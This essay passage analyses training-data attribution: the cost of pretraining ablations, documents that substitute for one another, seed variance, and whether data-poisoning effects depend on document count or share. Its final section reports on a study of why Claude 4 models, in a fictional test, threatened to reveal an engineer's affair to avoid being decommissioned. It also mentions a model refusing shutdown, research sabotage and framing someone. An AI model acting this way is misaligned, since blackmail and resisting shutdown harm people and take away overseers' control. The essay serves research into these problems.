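Training five versions with four seeds each takes 20 pretraining runs. At two dollars per processor-hour, 20 runs the size of those by Li, Chen and colleagues would cost less than $8,000. But their models scored only 31% to 33% on a general exam where guessing gets 25%, so models that small may be unable to weigh a file of evidence. Twenty runs the size of those by Tice and colleagues would cost about $800,000.

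The main test would use invented events whose names and details appear nowhere in the corpus. They should involve sports clubs and family firms as well as ministries, because conspiratorial framing isn't tied to a topic. Each event would come with a short file of evidence, with half the files pointing to an accident and half to a real cover-up. Some files would include an irrelevant coincidence, such as an inspector's retirement. After the model explains the event, the researcher could add a report that rules out a plot and see whether the model drops any suggestion of a plot or treats the report as part of it.

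Separate questions about the moon landing and other existing conspiracy theories would measure whether the model recites them and whether it endorses them. If the model stops reciting those theories but explains invented events the same way as before, the text deleted from its pretraining data taught it particular theories but wasn't necessary for the habit of conspiratorial framing.

The traits in *CONSPIRED* could be used to score the written explanations, but people should do at least some of the scoring. In the main comparison by Bates and colleagues, the best model scored about 61 out of 100 at identifying an excerpt's main trait, compared with about 70 for people.

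The table shows what the main patterns would mean. "Lower" means that, given files that point to an accident, the models infer fewer plots than models trained on the full corpus do. "Same" means that any difference is within the noise.

| Endorsing text removed | Both removed | Debunking text removed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Same | Endorsing text fosters the habit, and debunkings matter little |
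| Lower | Less low, or same | Higher | Endorsing text fosters the habit, and debunkings restrain it |
| Same | Lower | Same | Either kind of text is enough to teach the habit |
| Same | Lower | Lower | Debunkings foster the habit, perhaps by repeating the theories |
| Same | Same | Same | The habit doesn't depend on either kind of text, or the filter missed too much |

If nothing changes, the models may have learned the habit from spy novels or from accurate reports of real scandals. The researcher should test the base models, then give them all the same post-training and test them again, since the 4chan experiment showed that post-training can reverse the models' ranking. A difference that appears only in the base models would mean that the corpus shaped the habit but post-training removed it.

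Models that infer fewer plots haven't necessarily improved, because they may also have stopped recognising real cover-ups. The researcher should therefore calculate discrimination and the criterion from both halves of the files, to separate better judgement from a general reluctance to infer a plot.

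## Why attribution is harder for large production models

The experiment on conspiratorial text is affordable with models of about 7 billion parameters. The assistants that most people use are much larger, usually come from a single pretraining run, and were trained on corpora that their developers keep private. Each difference makes it harder to trace a habit to particular documents.

### The cost of pretraining again

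A rule of thumb gives the computation in a pretraining run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the gradients takes about twice as many operations. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, so each run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations each, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that, because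 McCandlish said only "most", the strongest Claude models could have used more than that.

The table compares the two scales. It assumes two dollars per processor-hour and the same efficiency as in Tice and colleagues' runs.

| Number of runs | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | A model that takes 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $176 million |
| 20 (five corpora, four seeds each) | $800,000 | $3.5 billion |
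| 100 | $4 million | $18 billion |

Twenty runs of 10²⁶ operations would take four times as much computation as Grok 4. The last row matters for checking attribution scores because *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the influence approximation of that name, estimates that a proper check takes 100 to 500 models, each retrained on a different subset of the data. Influence functions produce scores without retraining, but at this scale checking whether the scores are right takes too much computation for anyone to do it.

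The gap between ablation experiments and frontier training runs is also widening. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an ablation that uses a hundredth of the compute of a frontier run this year would use a five-hundredth of the compute of one next year.

### Documents that can replace one another

Suppose removing 1,000 distrustful documents from a model's pretraining data lowers the share of official statements it doubts by 30 percentage points. The effect of removing one of those documents depends on how their effects combine.

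| How the documents combine | Effect of removing one | Sum of the 1,000 separate effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough to teach the habit | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.03 | 30 | 30 |
| The model needs every one of them | 30 | 30,000 | 30 |

If any one document in a group is enough to teach a model a habit, each document's individual score is zero, even though the group is the whole cause. Influence functions have the same problem. Once a model has learned the habit from 999 documents, it already predicts the last one well, so that document's gradient is small.

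Retraining on random subsets doesn't help either. If a researcher keeps a random half of the corpus each time, the chance that the half leaves out all 1,000 documents is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Every retrained model would have the habit, and the researcher would conclude that these documents don't matter. To find the effect, the researcher has to delete the whole group at once, which requires knowing beforehand which documents belong to it.

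Training texts that look different can teach a model the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a model's training data. The model still learned to handle it from related constructions. Similarly, a model might learn from spy novels what it would otherwise have learned from conspiracist writing.

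Influence scores may help find such substitutes. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and looked for influential sentences that a filter for the pattern had missed. Removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. After an ablation that seems to have failed, a researcher could likewise calculate influence in the filtered model and remove the documents that rank highest. But each round requires another pretraining run, and Dai and colleagues used corpora of at most 100 million words or tokens, small enough that a run takes little compute.

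### A single run from many possible ones

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how the whole distribution would shift if certain examples were missing from the data. This makes the variation between seeds part of what attribution should explain, whereas researchers usually treat it as a nuisance and average over it.

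Suppose half of all training runs on the full corpus produce a model that responds with doubt to 90% of official statements, and the other half produce one that does so for 10%. If the corpus excludes a certain set of forum threads, every run produces a model that does so for 50%. The average is 50% in both cases, so comparing averages shows no effect from the threads, even though a developer who trains only one model gets an extreme one because of them.

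Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose several measures. Besides the change in the average, a researcher can calculate the change in variance, here from 1,600 to 0. A researcher can also calculate the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution must move to match the other and is 40 points here.

In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, influence functions were used to choose examples whose removal should reduce this variation, and retraining without them did reduce it. These tests used only small models, so it isn't known whether documents in a web-sized corpus affect how much a disposition varies between runs in this way.

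Their approach also explains an older disappointment. Earlier studies had found that influence functions predict poorly what happens when researchers remove a single example and retrain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the estimates may be sound but that the effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between runs. If d is the true difference between two corpora and s is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between the two averages is twice its standard error when:

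runs per corpus = 8s² / d²

With s at 3 percentage points, measuring a difference of 1 point takes 72 runs per corpus. Measuring a difference of 0.03 points, the effect of one document in the middle row of the last table, takes 80,000 runs per corpus. At $40,000 a run, the runs for both corpora would cost $6.4 billion, even with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Influence functions could save some of this work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a researcher can add the estimated change to each of several models trained on the full corpus and get approximately the models that retraining without the example would have produced. This still requires several full runs, because a single run gives no information about the spread, and a developer normally has only one run for each production model.

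Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also think averaging over many runs takes too much compute, and in *Prototype Language Models* they change the model's architecture instead. Their model builds each prediction from a small number of "prototypes", internal patterns that training keeps close to clusters of similar text. A researcher can check which prototypes contributed to a word and look up the text close to them. Attribution is about 500 times faster than with comparable methods on ordinary models. The model's average accuracy on standard tests is at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of matched ordinary models.

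The largest of these models has 1.6 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 50 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is at most about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/200,000 of 10²⁶. An active prototype also shows which text the model represents similarly, but not whether the habit would be missing without that text.

### Share or number of documents

Since nobody can afford ablations at full size, researchers have to extrapolate from small models. To do so, they need to know whether an effect depends on the number of certain documents or on their share of the corpus.

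The best evidence comes from work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The attack took about the same number of planted documents at every model size, even though the largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest.

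If dispositions depend on the number of documents that express them rather than on their share of the corpus, small experiments understate the risk to large models. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens on AI behaviour, or 1% of their corpus. In Olmo 3's final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, the same amount would be only 0.09%. Filtering would also be much harder. Suppose 2% of Olmo 3's 3.9 billion documents endorse a conspiracy theory. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 780,000. These may be harmless if share matters, since they make up only 0.02% of the corpus, but if number matters, they could be far more than enough to lead the model to endorse the theory.

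A disposition may depend on the share of the corpus that teaches it rather than on the number of documents that do. A hidden behaviour usually depends on a rare trigger, and nothing else in the corpus teaches the model to respond to that trigger differently. Documents that express distrust of official statements, however, compete with many others that report such statements without suspicion. In Krestnikov's experiments on consistent errors, which answers the models preferred depended heavily on how common the errors were. Distrust that appears only when a prompt looks like a conspiracist forum has little competition, so it might still depend on the number of documents, while distrust of every official statement might depend on their share.

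Researchers could use two corpora of different sizes to test whether the strength of a distrustful habit depends on the number of distrustful tokens or their share of the corpus. They might add 20 million distrustful tokens to a corpus of 20 billion, and either 20 million or 140 million to a corpus of 140 billion. The number matters if 20 million tokens produce an equally strong habit with both corpora, and the share matters if the larger corpus needs 140 million to match the model trained on the smaller one. Model size should stay the same in one set of runs and grow with the corpus in another, because a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

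### What developers keep private

Someone who can only query a model can measure its habits but can't calculate gradients. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, outsiders can calculate gradients and find trait directions, but they still can't search the training data. Olmo 3 was released with its training data and checkpoints as well, but by the rule of thumb, training its 32-billion-parameter version took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of 10²⁶.

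Commercial developers publish little even about the scale of their training. Epoch AI had to estimate the computation used to train several models from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures. In December 2026, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve, which shows how well each of its models predicts text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. The curve helps track progress, but it gives only one number for each model and doesn't show which documents the model trained on.

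Private post-training adds another unknown, and it has become a larger part of the process. Epoch AI believes OpenAI put more of its effort for GPT-5 into scaling post-training because it brought better returns than pretraining. If outsiders find that such a model doubts official statements, they can't do the simplest check on whether the habit came from pretraining, which is to ask the base model the same questions.

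Developers can run that check themselves, since they have the data, checkpoints and parameters. Anthropic's explanation of why Claude resorted to blackmail in tests is a good example of how much they can learn with that access.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude handles a company's email and learns that it is about to be decommissioned and that the man in charge of this is having an affair. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless he backed down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause for Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* and concluded that the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction.

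They had considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered some situations, and in those the model behaved as its pretraining data suggested an AI would.

There is good evidence for a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acts on its own and uses tools. Better safety data also reduced misconduct across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime). Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant avoiding such misconduct lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.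 Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked about as well, even though this data looked nothing like the test scenarios.

That shows what safety training could have prevented, but not where the behaviour came from. To test whether Claude was relying on a general idea of how AIs behave, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 behaved badly fairly often as Claude, and considerably worse under randomly chosen names. Safety training had apparently taught the model to associate Claude with good conduct, and the model relied on other expectations when it played a different AI. The result counts against the idea that training had rewarded Claude for misconduct, because in that case the name Claude should have made the behaviour worse. It doesn't show which text those other expectations came from.

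Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectations directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and then on a generic set of conversations. This model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained without the stories. Training on a larger set of documents, which combined such stories with texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

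The models trained on the constitution documents also kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, and even the model that hadn't trained on them became better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training hadn't caused the problem. The argument is weaker than it looks, because they trained only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they expected to reduce misconduct. A side effect of training in coding or other skills wouldn't show up in such a run.

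The experiments are strong evidence that safety training had a gap and that training on documents can correct a model's predictions about how AIs behave. It is less certain that science fiction caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In Tice and colleagues' ablation, adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices far more than removing the existing text about AI did. The fall from 65% to 19% therefore doesn't show how much the suspected stories contributed. The model might also have learned to predict blackmail by training on thrillers about people, since the scenario has a threatened character, a secret and a deadline. Kutasov and colleagues compared the model trained on 14 million tokens of stories with one that had no stories, but they didn't compare it with one trained on stories without AIs.

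Still, science fiction is a reasonable guess. Much of what a base model has learned about how AIs behave must come from text about them, and Tice and colleagues showed in smaller models that such text can affect a model's choices. When Grosse and colleagues traced a 52-billion-parameter model's refusal to be shut down, the most influential passage they found was also science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues can rule out reports about their test as the source of Claude's behaviour, because Anthropic published the test only after pretraining the models. They also wanted to stop the behaviour, and didn't need to know which stories had caused it to do that.

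To attribute the blackmail to those stories, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without them and then give it the same post-training. It has not reported doing so. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Sonnet 4 took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. At the rate used above, one run of that size would cost about $88 million. A smaller model would cost less to train, but it might not be able to follow the emails well enough to attempt blackmail.

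A less expensive step would be to calculate which pretraining documents most influence whether the model threatens Kyle or accepts the shutdown. If stories about AIs ranked well above thrillers about people, there would be stronger evidence that science fiction contributed to the behavior, and Anthropic would know which documents to leave out if it ever ran the full experiment.
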